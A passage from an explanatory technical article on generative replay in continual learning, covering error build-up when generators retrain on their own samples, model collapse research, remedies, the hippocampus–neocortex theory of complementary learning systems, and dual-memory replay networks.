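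The control helps explain what replay does in a network that keeps its weights. The weights already encode the old tasks, so the replayed samples only have to counter weight changes that would disrupt those tasks. A sample can do this without containing everything needed to learn the class from scratch. The results with weak replay therefore depend on a solver that learned each task well from real data and has not drifted far since.

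All of these tests used small greyscale digits, whose general shape even a tiny VAE can capture. On colour photographs, the samples from a standard VAE were too poor to prevent forgetting, so van de Ven and colleagues replayed the network's internal features instead.

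## How errors build up when a generator learns from its own samples

In generative replay, a generator trains on real images of a task only when the task is new. Suppose the digits 0 and 1 come first, then 2 and 3, then 4 and 5. The first generator learns 0 and 1 from real images, the second learns them from the first generator's samples, and the third learns them from the second generator's samples. After T tasks, task j has gone through T − j copies, one for each later update. With ten tasks, the oldest has gone through nine copies and the newest through none.

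The argument that generative replay equals joint training depends on the generator being perfect at each of these updates. In practice, a generator makes small errors, and the next generator trains on them as if they were real data. The system no longer has any real images of the old task to correct them.

### Small errors over many copies

Two invented examples show how fast small errors can compound. They are illustrations, not measurements of any replay system.

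A simple example is a generator that is a normal distribution over a single number. Each round draws 100 samples from the current distribution and fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which sets the variance to the samples' average squared distance from their own mean. The samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is on average only 99% of the old one. After 50 rounds, 0.99^50, or about 61%, of the original variance remains on average. A few runs with large variances pull up that average, so most runs keep less, with a median of about 36%.

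Dividing by 99 instead of 100 keeps the average variance across runs constant, but the distribution still collapses. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 if the number of samples per round stays fixed. The average stays constant only because an ever smaller share of runs has an ever larger variance. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the process as a random walk, accelerated by biased estimates, in which each refit moves the model's parameters a random step and nothing pulls them back.

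Replay can partly limit this build-up of errors because a generator can produce as many samples as the computing budget allows. With 10,000 samples per round, the normal distribution would keep 99.5% of its variance on average after 50 rounds. In their split MNIST experiments, van de Ven and colleagues replayed 256,000 images per task, so having too few samples was probably not their main problem. Errors in how the generator fits its data are more serious because extra samples do not remove them.

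As another example, suppose each copy makes 2% of the remaining correct labels wrong, and no later copy corrects them. The oldest of ten tasks is copied nine times, which leaves 0.98^9, or about 83%, of its labels correct. The oldest of 40 tasks is copied 39 times, which leaves 0.98^39, or about 45%, correct.

Assuming that no errors get repaired is pessimistic. At this rate, accuracy in the chain of MNIST solvers that Shin and colleagues trained would have fallen from 98.81% to about 91% in four copies, but it fell only to 98.56%. A solver tends to correct scattered label errors because, if most of its training images of 4 are labeled correctly, it will usually learn to label all of them 4. This does not correct an error that recurs for the same kind of image, such as always labeling a 4 with a closed top as 9.

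### What goes wrong in the samples

Blurring is the most visible failure. If a generator smooths its images slightly, the next generator trains on the smoothed images and smooths them again. Lesort, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Models from the perspective of Continual Learning*, trained several kinds of generator on ten tasks of one class each. They then trained a classifier on the final generator's samples and tested it on real images. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small greyscale clothing images. A class-conditional generator takes the desired class as an extra input.

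| Generator | MNIST, joint training | MNIST, replay | Fashion-MNIST, joint training | Fashion-MNIST, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 97.10% | 95.81% | 83.27% | 81.52% |
| Class-conditional GAN | 96.65% | 93.89% | 80.09% | 72.98% |
| VAE | 96.88% | 79.38% | 80.21% | 54.49% |
| Class-conditional VAE | 96.17% | 84.95% | 79.51% | 68.70% |

When trained on all the MNIST data at once, the VAE did about as well as the GAN. With replay, the VAE's final result was 17.5 points lower than that, while the GAN's was only 1.3 points lower. So a generator that does well after one round of training may still be a poor choice for replay.

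On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, generative replay failed even with a GAN as the generator. Its first images of planes were roughly recognisable, but after ten tasks its samples were blurry and the classes indistinguishable. Training the generator on its own samples was only part of the problem, because even separate generators for each class did not produce samples good enough to train an accurate classifier.

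Rare cases can disappear without any visible loss of quality. Suppose one in 1,000 training images is a 7 with a bar through it. A set of 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of containing no barred 7s, which would leave the next generator with no examples to learn from. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late collapse, the output narrows until it barely resembles the original data. In their analysis, a generator that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training sample always ends up producing a single case, and each case's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share of the data. A GAN can lose whole groups of images faster than this, since it may leave out part of the data in any round of training.

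Classes can also drift out of proportion. An ordinary generator produces them roughly as often as they occurred in its last training set. If each task adds one class, and every training set is half real and half generated, the first class's share falls to 1/2 after the second task, 1/4 after the third and 1/512 after the tenth. Lesort, Gepperth and colleagues (2018), in *Marginal Replay vs Conditional Replay for Continual Learning*, found that the oldest classes became strongly under-represented in this way. They restored the balance by generating more old samples for each new task, so each task took more computation than the last. When they generated only a tenth as many, the imbalance strongly impaired classification. Giving replayed samples more weight in the loss, as van de Ven and Tolias did, can also correct the imbalance without extra samples.

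Ambiguous samples lead to wrong labels, especially if the system uses hard labels. Wu, Herranz and colleagues (2018), in *Memory Replay GANs*, saw this on the SVHN house numbers, where a generator without class labels often drew ambiguous digits. They added one digit per task and used a classifier trained on real images to check whether the generated images showed the right digit.

| Training of the generator | After 5 digits | After 10 digits |
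|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 85.30% | 84.82% |
| Replay without class labels | 61.29% | 47.28% |
| Class-conditional replay | 80.90% | 66.50% |
| Class-conditional replay with alignment | 76.05% | 66.78% |

A generator may also be too small for all the tasks together. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept their network small for SVHN and attributed the remaining degradation to its size. Their results suggest that copying caused more of it. Joint training gave almost the same result for ten digits as for five, so the network was large enough for ten digits at that quality. A small network could still contribute indirectly by making each copy less accurate.

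Shumailov and colleagues note that, if there are no other errors, a model that is too simple for its data does damage only in the first generation, because its successors can reproduce its simplified output exactly. This assumes that the data stay the same. In continual learning, each task adds something new to represent, so the damage can recur.

### Whether replay only moves the forgetting

*Generative Feature-driven Image Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) states that replay partly shifts catastrophic forgetting from the classifier to the generative model, because the generative model must also train continually. The common objection that replay protects the solver by giving the problem to the generator is a less careful version of this claim.

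The usual reply is that the samples do not have to be good. On split MNIST, even a tiny VAE that drew poor digits protected the solver fairly well. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for text. Instead of storing examples, the model generates replay text before it trains on a new task, and the training then limits changes to its predictions on that text. This eliminated forgetting in a toy experiment, and in language models it worked nearly as well as replaying real data.

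Poor samples harm the generator more than the solver. A solver can still learn something correct from a crude 3 labelled "3", because the label is right. The generator learns to reproduce the image itself, so training on crude 3s teaches it to draw crude 3s. These copies remain useful to the solver only while they still look like members of their class.

A GAN trained on ten MNIST tasks still produced adequate samples after nine rounds of learning from its own output. Errors built up too far in a VAE on the same tasks, and they do so more generally on long task sequences and natural images, where plain replay breaks down. Language models are less vulnerable at the start because pre-training has already made them good generators, but success after a few updates does not show that their samples would remain adequate after many.

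### Model collapse and the protection from real data

Researchers have studied the same recursion under the name model collapse, mostly because future models may train on web text and images generated by earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text from the previous one. Performance worsened over the generations, but it fell only slightly when a random 10% of the original data was kept in every round. The runs with original data also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

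In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing all earlier data with each generation's samples and adding those samples to the original data and the samples of earlier generations. Replacement made language models, molecule generators and VAEs worse. A sequence of VAEs trained on photographs of faces ended up producing essentially a single face. When the data accumulated, the language models did not get worse. The VAEs still did, though much more slowly, and they stopped generating details such as glasses.

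Estimating a single average shows why accumulation helps. Suppose a fresh set of samples gives an estimate with a random error of variance v.

- If each set replaces the last, the errors add up, and the variance after n fits is nv.
- If all the data accumulate, the newest set makes up only 1/i of the data at fit i. Its error shifts the estimate by 1/i as much and adds v/i². The total never exceeds 1.65v.
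- If only the newest samples remain, but fit i uses i times as many of them, each fit adds v/i. The total then grows without limit, but only logarithmically.

After 50 fits, the variance is 50v with replacement, 1.6v with accumulation and 4.5v with growing sets of new samples. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the corresponding results for linear regression. When they trained their language models on growing sets of purely synthetic text, the models still got worse, but more slowly.

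Generative replay without stored data replaces its old data after each task. It discards the task's real images, and usually the older generators and their samples as well. Each new training set contains real images, but only of the new task. During the tenth task of class-incremental learning, for example, half of the images may be real, but none of those show a class from the first task. Drawing more samples can slow the growth of errors, but the system has no original data to keep its generator close to the real distribution. Storing some original images would provide this, but the system would then depend on stored data.

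Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough to prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites proofs that training stays stable if the first model is accurate enough and the share of real data remains high. It also cites Dohmatob and colleagues' result that collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress.

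Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that keeps growing from one generation to the next, so a model that has only stopped improving may not count. Accumulating data can prevent this growth, but *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that it leaves the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. There is less disagreement about models that train only on synthetic data, the case closest to replay. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable in that case.

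In *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025) examined replay as a form of model collapse. They trained GANs and diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, on photographs of 102 kinds of flowers, then repeatedly retrained each model on its own samples. Within a few rounds, a classifier trained on the labelled samples did little better than chance on real flowers. The link between images and labels broke down faster than the images drifted from the originals. Each synthetic set was only as large as the original, so a replay system that drew more samples might degrade more slowly. Still, the contrast with the MNIST chain suggests that results on digits do not reliably predict results on harder images.

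Zverev and colleagues also tested DDGR, a replay method that uses a diffusion model, on five tasks from CIFAR-100. Using the solver's internal features, a linear classifier could distinguish real from replayed images with at least 99.9% accuracy. This difference could harm class-incremental learning even if the replayed images look good. During training, old classes appear only as generated images and new classes only as real ones, so the solver could learn to treat traces of the generator as evidence for an old class. Test images are all real and lack these traces, which would bias the solver towards the newest classes. The experiment did not establish that the solver relied on these traces.

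### Remedies

Class-conditional sampling addresses both wrong labels and unequal numbers of samples per class. The system sets the generator to produce a 4 and labels the result "4", so it doesn't need the old solver to label samples, and it can generate the same number for every class. Lesort, Gepperth and colleagues found that this worked better than ordinary replay when they generated few samples, and slightly worse when they generated many. In the SVHN table, class-conditional sampling raised the final score from 47% to 67%.

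A label given to the generator can still become wrong, because a generator asked for a 4 may gradually start to draw something else. The labels from Zverev and colleagues' flower generators became nearly useless even though the generators were class-conditional. In the comparison of generators on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, class-conditioning improved the VAE but made the GAN worse. That comparison gave the unconditional generators an advantage, though, because a network trained on all the real data labelled their samples.

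Filtering removes suspect data before or during training. *ForTIFAI* (2025) proposes a loss for language models that ignores the words they already predict with high confidence, since a model's own output tends to contain too many of these. Models trained this way could train on over 2.3 times more synthetic data before collapse began, so the method delays collapse without preventing it. An image system might do the reverse and discard samples that the old solver classifies with low confidence. This would reduce label errors, but it would probably also remove unusual members of a class and speed up the loss of rare cases.

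Another approach aligns the new generator with the old one. Wu and colleagues start the new generator as a copy of the old and give both the same class and the same random input. Training penalises the squared difference between each pixel in the two resulting images. On four classes of indoor and outdoor scenes, a classifier recognised 81.03% of the generated images correctly, against 15.40% for replay without class labels. Most of that gain came from the class labels, since class-conditional replay without alignment reached 79.19%. On SVHN, alignment made almost no difference after ten digits and gave worse results after five. *Generative Feature-driven Image Replay for Continual Learning* warns that images aligned this way become increasingly corrupted over long sequences. It describes an alternative that adds new parameters to the generator for each task, which has worked on long sequences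 but means the generator keeps growing.

Alignment helped much more in diffusion models, which learn to predict the noise in a noisy image. In standard replay, the old model generates a clean image, the system adds noise to it, and the new model learns to predict that noise. Any blur in the generated image becomes part of what the new model learns. *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation* (Masip, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2023) found that images of old classes lost their detail within five tasks. In the paper's alternative, the new model learns to match the old model's noise prediction for the same noisy image. The generated image is then only an input, so its blur is no longer the target.

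Matching the old model's predictions reduced the Fréchet Inception distance on Fashion-MNIST, which compares the statistics of real and generated images (lower is better), from 211.8 to 23.5. The accuracy of a classifier trained with the replayed images rose from 50% to 72%, compared with 92% for joint training. On CIFAR-10, it rose only from 26% to 31%, compared with 77% for joint training. Even matching predictions on pure noise worked better than standard replay, although the model then tended to generate too many images from the newest task. Masip and colleagues generated the replay images in very few steps, two for Fashion-MNIST and ten for CIFAR-10, which made the results of standard replay worse than necessary. Standard replay improved with 100 steps, but matching the old model's predictions was still better.

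### Repairing a network with its own samples

Sleep can repair human memories that later learning has disturbed, without any new input. Zhou, Yeung and Schapiro (2023), in *Self-recovery of memory via generative replay*, tested whether networks could recover memories in a similar way. After the last task, they trained each network only on samples it had generated.

Standard generative replay gained 0.00 percentage points from offline replay in all three settings of split MNIST. The solver had produced the labels itself, so its outputs already matched them. With no error to reduce, this kind of offline replay cannot undo earlier damage.

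One proposed fix is a VAE whose classifier reads the decoder's output instead of the original image. In the offline phase, the decoder turns a random code into an image, and the classifier labels it. The network then passes this image through the encoder, decoder and classifier again. The second image and label usually differ from the first ones, and training reduces the difference.

Accuracy on split MNIST rose by 3.24 points in the task-incremental setting, 23.30 in the domain-incremental setting and 23.91 in the class-incremental setting. The gains on CIFAR-100 were 3.30, 6.55 and 8.59 points. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the labels among the generated images on split MNIST, accuracy fell by 9 to 33 points, so the network needed correctly labelled images to recover.

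The task- and domain-incremental experiments switched off replay between tasks to leave room for improvement. Their gains therefore show recovery from unprotected training and are weak evidence of how much the method would add to a system that already uses replay. The offline phase's only source of information is also the network's own weights, so it can realign the encoder and classifier with what the decoder still produces, but it cannot recover images that the decoder has lost.

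## Why use two memories, one fast and one slow

A second memory could hold new tasks until there are several to pass to the generator together, which would reduce how often the generator has to recopy its old tasks. The idea of pairing a fast memory with a slow one is older than generative replay and comes from a theory of how the brain can remember a single event without disturbing what it already knows.

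### The hippocampus and the neocortex

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that mammals have two learning systems with opposite strengths. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe, quickly stores individual experiences. The neocortex, the large outer layer of the brain, gradually learns what many experiences have in common.

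The theory explains a pattern of memory loss seen after damage to the hippocampal system. After surgeons removed large parts of this system on both sides of the brain, a patient known as HM had severe trouble remembering new events and events from the weeks and months before the operation. HM's intellect and older memories seemed intact. Patients with similar damage could still learn skills through practice, such as reading mirror-reversed print.

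Animal experiments suggest that memories depend less on the hippocampus as they age. Kim and Fanselow gave rats 15 pairings of a tone with a shock, then destroyed the hippocampus 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later. Rats that had the operation after one day showed hardly any fear of the place where they had been shocked. The longer the delay, the more fear the rats showed. Fading alone would have made the older memories weaker, so the memory must have changed its form or location before the operation.

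According to the theory, the hippocampus stores a compressed version of the neocortex's activity during an experience. Later, a fragment of that activity can reactivate the whole pattern, a process called pattern completion. Return connections then reinstate the pattern in the neocortex. Reinstatement can happen during deliberate recall, rest or sleep. Each time, it changes the neocortical connections slightly, until the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus, a gradual transfer called consolidation.

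McClelland and colleagues also describe the process with two equations, where S_h and S_c are the strengths of the hippocampal and neocortical memories:

S_h(t) = S_h(0) · exp(−D_h·t)

dS_c/dt = C · S_h · (1 − S_c) − D_c · S_c

The hippocampal memory, with strength S_h, decays at rate D_h. While it lasts, it strengthens the neocortical memory, S_c, at a rate set by C, and the neocortical memory decays at rate D_c. Without neocortical decay, S_c would end at 1 − [1 − S_c(0)] · exp(−C·S_h(0)/D_h), so its final strength depends on how fast consolidation is relative to hippocampal decay. With the values fitted to Kim and Fanselow's rats (C = 0.04 and D_h = 0.05 per day, S_h(0) = 0.8 and S_c(0) = 0.03), the final strength would be about 0.49. For people's memories of old television programmes, the fitted values of C and D_h were both 0.001 per day, which implies consolidation over years.

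### Why the two systems need different codes

The neocortex has to learn slowly for two reasons. First, a single experience is a poor guide to what is generally true. For example, a running estimate might move a fraction ε of the way towards each new observation. If ε is 1, the estimate is the latest observation. If the observations are independent, the estimate eventually becomes as accurate as the plain average of (2 − ε)/ε observations, which is 19 for ε = 0.1 and 199 for ε = 0.01. Second, the best change to one connection depends on all the others, so large simultaneous changes can undermine one another.

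Overlapping codes help the neocortex generalise. McClelland and colleagues demonstrated this with a network, designed by Rumelhart, that had learned facts about plants and animals. They then taught it only what kind of thing a sparrow is, while still training it on the old facts. The network developed an internal code for the sparrow similar to those for the robin and the canary, and it correctly answered other questions about sparrows without training on them.

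The same overlap causes interference, and larger weight changes cause more of it. A system that stores an event after one exposure must make large changes, so it needs codes that overlap very little. In *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland illustrated how the hippocampus could produce such codes. The example has five input units and ten pair units, one for each pair of inputs, which respond only when both inputs in the pair are active. If one experience activates inputs 1, 2 and 3, and another activates 2, 3 and 4, they share two of their three active inputs (67%) but only one of their three active pair units (33%). If each unit instead required three active inputs, the two experiences would activate no units in common.

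Activity in the hippocampus is sparse: few neurons are active at once. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 0.5–1% are active in the dentate gyrus, the part most associated with separating similar patterns, and about 2.5% in the neighbouring region CA3. This compares with 7–10% in the entorhinal cortex, through which most of the input arrives. Two random patterns in the dentate gyrus would share, on average, at most about 1% of their active neurons, because a neuron active in one pattern has at most about a 1% chance of being active in the other.

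However, because the hippocampus uses separate codes, what it stores about one dog is of little use for recognising another. Its capacity is also limited. The theory therefore requires both systems.

### Blocked and interleaved learning

To show why new knowledge should enter the neocortex gradually, McClelland and colleagues taught Rumelhart's network about penguins. The network receives a concept and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and has to activate every correct completion, such as "grow", "move" and "fly". After training the network for 500 passes through the original facts, they added that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly.

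In blocked learning, which the paper calls focused learning, the network trained only on the penguin facts. In interleaved learning, it trained on the penguin facts mixed with all the original ones. The learning rate was the same in both conditions.

The network learned about penguins much faster with blocked learning, but it began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and do not fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, because fish can do the same things as penguins. Its answers about other birds became much worse, though the damage was less severe than in McCloskey and Cohen's experiments. With interleaved learning, the network needed more presentations of the penguin facts but eventually learned them with very little interference.

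Interleaved learning here is joint training, since it uses every original fact. The simulation therefore doesn't explain where a brain would get the old facts. McClelland and colleagues suggest that they could come from the environment, from reminiscence, or from spontaneous activity during sleep. The hippocampus could supply recent events, but its memories fade, so older knowledge might have to come from the neocortex itself. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the brain might mix replays of recent experiences with neocortical activity that is merely consistent with existing knowledge, which would be close to generative replay.

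The penguin was also a difficult case because it contradicted what the network had learned about birds. In later simulations, the same network quickly learned new facts that fitted its existing knowledge, without disrupting that knowledge, while conflicting facts still required interleaving. Kumaran and colleagues connect this with an experiment in which rats took weeks to learn where to find six flavours of food in an arena. The rats then learned two new flavour-location pairs from a single exposure to each, and still remembered them after surgeons removed the hippocampus two days later. The revised theory therefore holds that how fast the neocortex learns depends on prior knowledge.

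### The first artificial versions

French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, built a model with two parts. An early-processing network learned new items, and a final-storage network supplied pseudopatterns, the random input-output pairs used in pseudo-rehearsal. For each new item, the system followed these steps:

1. Present the new item to the early-processing network with its correct answer.
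2. Feed random inputs through the final-storage network and record its outputs.
3. Train the early-processing network on the new item and these pseudopatterns together, until every output is within 0.2 of its target.
4. Copy the early-processing network's weights into final storage, then move on to the next item.

French first tested whether slow learning alone would prevent forgetting. A network learned to reproduce 12 patterns and then trained only on two conflicting ones, with learning rates as low as 0.0001. Afterwards it never reproduced more than one of the original patterns correctly, and relearning them took as long as learning them the first time. According to French, McClelland and colleagues thought slow transfer would be enough. In fact, their penguin simulation also used interleaving, but French was right that they had not explained how to interleave old items that are no longer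 available.

In the main test of sequential learning, the system studied 20 members of the US Congress one at a time and had to identify each one's party from votes on 16 issues. After the last item, a standard network was within 0.2 of the target on about 40% of the items. Adding five pseudopatterns to each new item raised this to 65%, and adding 50 raised it to 85%. Forgetting also became more gradual. With 25 pseudopatterns, the average error was at or below the 0.2 threshold for the last eight items and only slightly above it for the six before them.

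Any string of 16 zeros and ones is a possible voting record, so random inputs suit this task far better than they suit images. The method is also very close to ordinary pseudo-rehearsal, even though it uses two networks. Final storage acts as the frozen copy of the old network, and it is no slower than early processing, because all its weights are replaced after every item. The baseline network had no pseudopatterns, so the gain is evidence for pseudo-rehearsal rather than for dividing memory into fast and slow parts.

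As the number of pseudopatterns increased, the network's internal representation of the category "cat" became concentrated in fewer units. French had earlier designed special learning rules to produce such compact representations and reduce overlap, but this network developed them without any such rule.

Ans and Rousset (1997), in *Avoiding catastrophic forgetting by coupling two reverberating neural networks*, also used two networks but generated pseudopatterns differently. Their networks learn to reproduce each input as well as give the correct answer.

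1. The second network starts with a random input, reproduces it, and feeds the reproduction back in as its next input. After several rounds, the activity has moved towards patterns that the network has learned.
2. The first network trains on the resulting pseudopatterns together with the new items.
3. The first network then generates pseudopatterns in the same way, and the second network trains on them.

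The two-weight model shows why feeding the input back can help. Replay protected task A only if the probe was a multiple of A's input, (1,1). Suppose the model also has a linear part that started from zero weights and learned to reproduce (1,1). This part turns any input (p, q) into two copies of the average of p and q. The useless probe (0,1) becomes (½,½), and replaying that with its old output prevents the forgetting completely. The harmful probe (1,−1) becomes (0,0), and replaying that has no effect. One pass is enough in this linear case, but a nonlinear network may need several.

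Ans and Rousset report that their method greatly reduced interference while keeping memories distributed across shared connections. They also proposed that the brain could use it to copy a memory from one region to another. Unlike French's copying of weights, this would not require the regions to have matching connections. French extended the pseudo-recurrent model to transfer knowledge the same way, so its two networks could differ in size.

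### Making fewer copies

Neither of these models was designed to reduce the number of copies. French's system retrains on pseudopatterns for every new item, just as a single network would. A fast memory that delays passing on its contents could need fewer copies.

In the earlier invented example, where each copy loses 2% of what remains of a task, a single generator that learns 40 tasks keeps 45% of the first one after 39 copies. If a fast memory holds five tasks at a time and the slow generator then learns them together, the slow generator changes only after every fifth task, or eight times in all. The first task therefore goes through eight copies, including the one that brings it into the slow memory, and 0.98^8, or 85%, of it remains.

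Average retention across all 40 tasks rises from 69% to 91%. The newest task does slightly worse because it has been copied once instead of not at all.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The fast memory holds its five tasks without loss, for example in a separate generator for each task. If it were a single generator that recopied its contents for each new task, the first task would go through four more copies and end at 78%.
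- Consolidating five tasks loses no more than adding one. If the loss per consolidation were above 9.4%, the first task would do worse than with a single generator. A loss proportional to the number of new tasks, at 10% per consolidation, would leave only 43%.
- Every copy loses the same fraction, and later training repairs none of the damage.
- The system can use both memories between consolidations. If nobody names the task at test time, it also has to work out which memory to trust.

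The second assumption matters most. Some copying errors arise every time a generator is trained on samples, regardless of how many new tasks it adds, so consolidating less often reduces them. Other errors arise because the generator has to make room for new material, and consolidating less often may not reduce those. However, a system that consolidates a fifth as often can train five times as long each time with the same total compute.

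If the system is allowed to keep the real data from five tasks, it can postpone its updates and train the slow generator on real images from all five. It needs a fast model only to perform the new tasks until that training happens.

### Three meanings of episodic and semantic

Papers on continual learning use the terms "episodic" and "semantic" for at least three different divisions of labour.

| Division | Fast or episodic part | Slow or semantic part |
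|---|---|---|
| Recent and old tasks | Models of the last few tasks | One model of all earlier tasks |
| Instances and categories | Knowledge of particular objects, such as one mug | Knowledge of kinds of object, such as mugs |
| Examples and averaged weights | Stored real examples | A network whose weights are a slow running average of another network's weights |

The argument about the number of copies applies to the division between recent and old tasks. In that design, both memories may hold the same kind of knowledge and differ mainly in how long they keep it. Separating instances from categories is closer to what psychologists mean by episodic and semantic memory, but it does not by itself reduce the number of copies. Storing real examples avoids copying errors in those examples but requires keeping data. Success with one of these designs is therefore weak evidence for the others.

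None of the three matches the original theory exactly. The contrast between stored examples and averaged weights resembles Kumaran and colleagues' contrast between a memory that keeps individual items and one that adjusts a fixed set of parameters to fit them all. But in McClelland and colleagues' account, memories of episodes and facts both depend on the hippocampus at first, and both can eventually enter the neocortex. Their theory therefore does not assign episodes permanently to the fast system and facts to the slow one.

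In their example, someone watches Neil Armstrong step onto the moon during a family reunion. The neocortex will retain Armstrong's words if the brain repeatedly reinstates them in different contexts, but it can retain the occasion only if the reinstatements include the reunion.

### What the brain evidence supports

There is good evidence that the hippocampus replays recent experiences. In rats, hippocampal cells that fired together while the animal explored a place fire together again when it later sleeps, but not during sleep before the exploration. Kumaran and colleagues report that these replays run about 20 times faster than the original experience and coincide with changes in neocortical activity. Disrupting the bursts of activity in which replay occurs impairs memory consolidation.

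These experiments show that replay helps a new memory last, but they do not test whether it protects old knowledge from new learning, which is its purpose in artificial networks. Barry and Love (2022) note in *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation* that there was no empirical evidence that replay is why animals avoid catastrophic forgetting. McClelland and colleagues cite a suggestive observation by Merzenich that highly repetitive practice made regions of sensory cortex lose their distinct responses and disrupted control of the limb. Interleaving different exercises corrected the problem, which supports interleaved practice but not necessarily replay.

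Replay in rats can combine parts of known routes into new shortcuts, follow paths the animal has seen but never taken, and favour places with rewards, so it is not always a faithful copy of an experience. This makes a generative account plausible, but producing a new route from familiar places is much simpler than imagining a new member of a category. Barry and Love say that nobody had yet found replay of imagined category members in the human brain.

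In one simulation, an image network that could already recognise 1,000 categories was trained on ten more. Between passes through the photographs, it also trained on artificial activity patterns for each new category. This improved its recognition of new photographs, especially early in learning. Because the ten categories were introduced together, the result concerns generalisation rather than forgetting.

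Researchers also disagree about where old episodic memories are stored. Standard consolidation theory holds that they move to the neocortex. Multiple trace theory holds that vivid, detailed recall always needs the hippocampus, and that memories that survive hippocampal damage are closer to factual knowledge of the event. *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex* (Fontaine and Alexandre, 2025) groups complementary learning systems theory with multiple trace theory, with only semantic memory in the neocortex. The Armstrong example shows that the 1995 version of complementary learning systems theory allowed for both kinds of memory there.

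Fontaine and Alexandre tested whether a model of the neocortex could store episodes. In their network, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and learning reduces the prediction errors. They trained it on images of the digits 4 and 7, then showed it the top half of a training image and had it fill in the rest. After training on 64 images, it could recall individual ones, but it was overfitted and reconstructed new images less well. After training on about 10,000, it could reconstruct images it saw in full, but it was worse at recalling them from halves and mostly produced typical digits. This supports having a separate store for large numbers of episodes, although the network was tiny, with hidden layers of 35 and 2 units, and a larger one might have held more.

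Hippocampal memories also support some generalisation. People who study the pairs A–B and B–C can infer a link between A and C, and this inference depends partly on the hippocampus. Kumaran and colleagues explain how it could work even if the hippocampus stores the two pairs in codes that don't overlap. In their account, A and C each reactivate a stored pair, both pairs activate B, and the activity circulates until all three items are active together.

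Some recent models treat human memory as generative. *GENESIS* (D'Alessandro, D'Amato and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 model by Spens and Burgess that pairs a generative model of the neocortex with a Hopfield network, which stores patterns as stable states and can recover them from partial cues. The neocortical model infers general knowledge and interacts with the Hopfield network to complete patterns.

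GENESIS connects the two systems more closely. A VAE that represents the neocortex compresses an image into a code. A second VAE, representing the hippocampus, compresses this code further and combines it with information about time to make a key. The episodic store keeps the key with the original code. To recall an episode, the model finds the key most similar to a cue, retrieves the code stored with it and runs that code through the cortical decoder. Every recalled image is therefore a reconstruction that depends on general knowledge.

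The model reproduced several features of human memory. Its accuracy at recognising images from lists of 5 to 200 fell as the lists grew, and fell further when the hippocampal VAE had less capacity. The cortical VAE could also generate combinations of digit and colour that were absent from its training data. These tests measure how closely the model resembles human memory, but not whether it retains old tasks while learning new ones.

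If a learner stores episodes as codes and its neocortical network keeps changing, the network may become unable to decode the codes it produced earlier. McClelland and colleagues proposed a similar problem as a partial explanation of why adults remember so little of early childhood. In their account, the neocortex's representations change rapidly in the first years of life, so hippocampal memories based on the early ones become hard to retrieve and interpret.

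## Short-term and long-term generative memories

Kamra and colleagues built the Deep Generative Dual Memory Network, which collects several tasks in a fast short-term memory before training a slow long-term memory on all of them together. The long-term generator therefore recopies its old tasks less often. The long-term memory is one large generator-solver pair, and the short-term memory is a set of small pairs, each learning a single task. All the generators are VAEs.

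1. When a task arrives, a free small pair trains on its real data. If a small pair already holds that task, the same pair trains on it again.
2. When every small pair is full, the system enters a sleep phase. The small generators produce samples and their solvers label them.
3. The large pair trains on these samples, mixed with samples from its own generator. The system then clears the small pairs for new tasks.
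4. At test time, a label names the task. If a small pair holds that task, its solver classifies the image. Otherwise the large pair's solver does.

The large pair therefore never trains on real images. Each task enters long-term memory through images made by a small generator. If a task returns after consolidation, the large pair reconstructs the incoming images, labels the reconstructions and passes them to a small pair as extra training data.

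### Dividing a fixed sample budget

Each update of a generator-solver pair may use at most N_max examples, new and replayed together. The rule for dividing them depends on n, the number of new examples, and on the pair's "age" a, which counts the examples it has trained on so far. If n + a is no more than N_max, the pair trains on all the new examples and generates a old ones. Otherwise, the new examples receive this share of the budget:

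new share = max[κ, n / (n + a)]

The constant κ sets a guaranteed minimum so that a pair with a long history can still learn something new. Generated samples fill the remainder.

Suppose the budget is 18,000, each task has 6,000 examples, and κ is still too small to matter. The table shows a single pair learning one task at a time.

| Task | Age before | New examples used | Replayed examples | New share |
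|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 18,000 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 25% |
| 4 | 36,000 | 2,571 | 15,429 | 14% |
| 5 | 54,000 | 1,800 | 16,200 | 10% |

The share of new examples falls faster than an equal split between tasks would, because the age also counts replayed examples. If the age counted only new examples, the fifth task would get an equal share of 20% and the tenth would get 10%. Under the actual rule, the tenth task gets 4%, unless κ sets a higher minimum.

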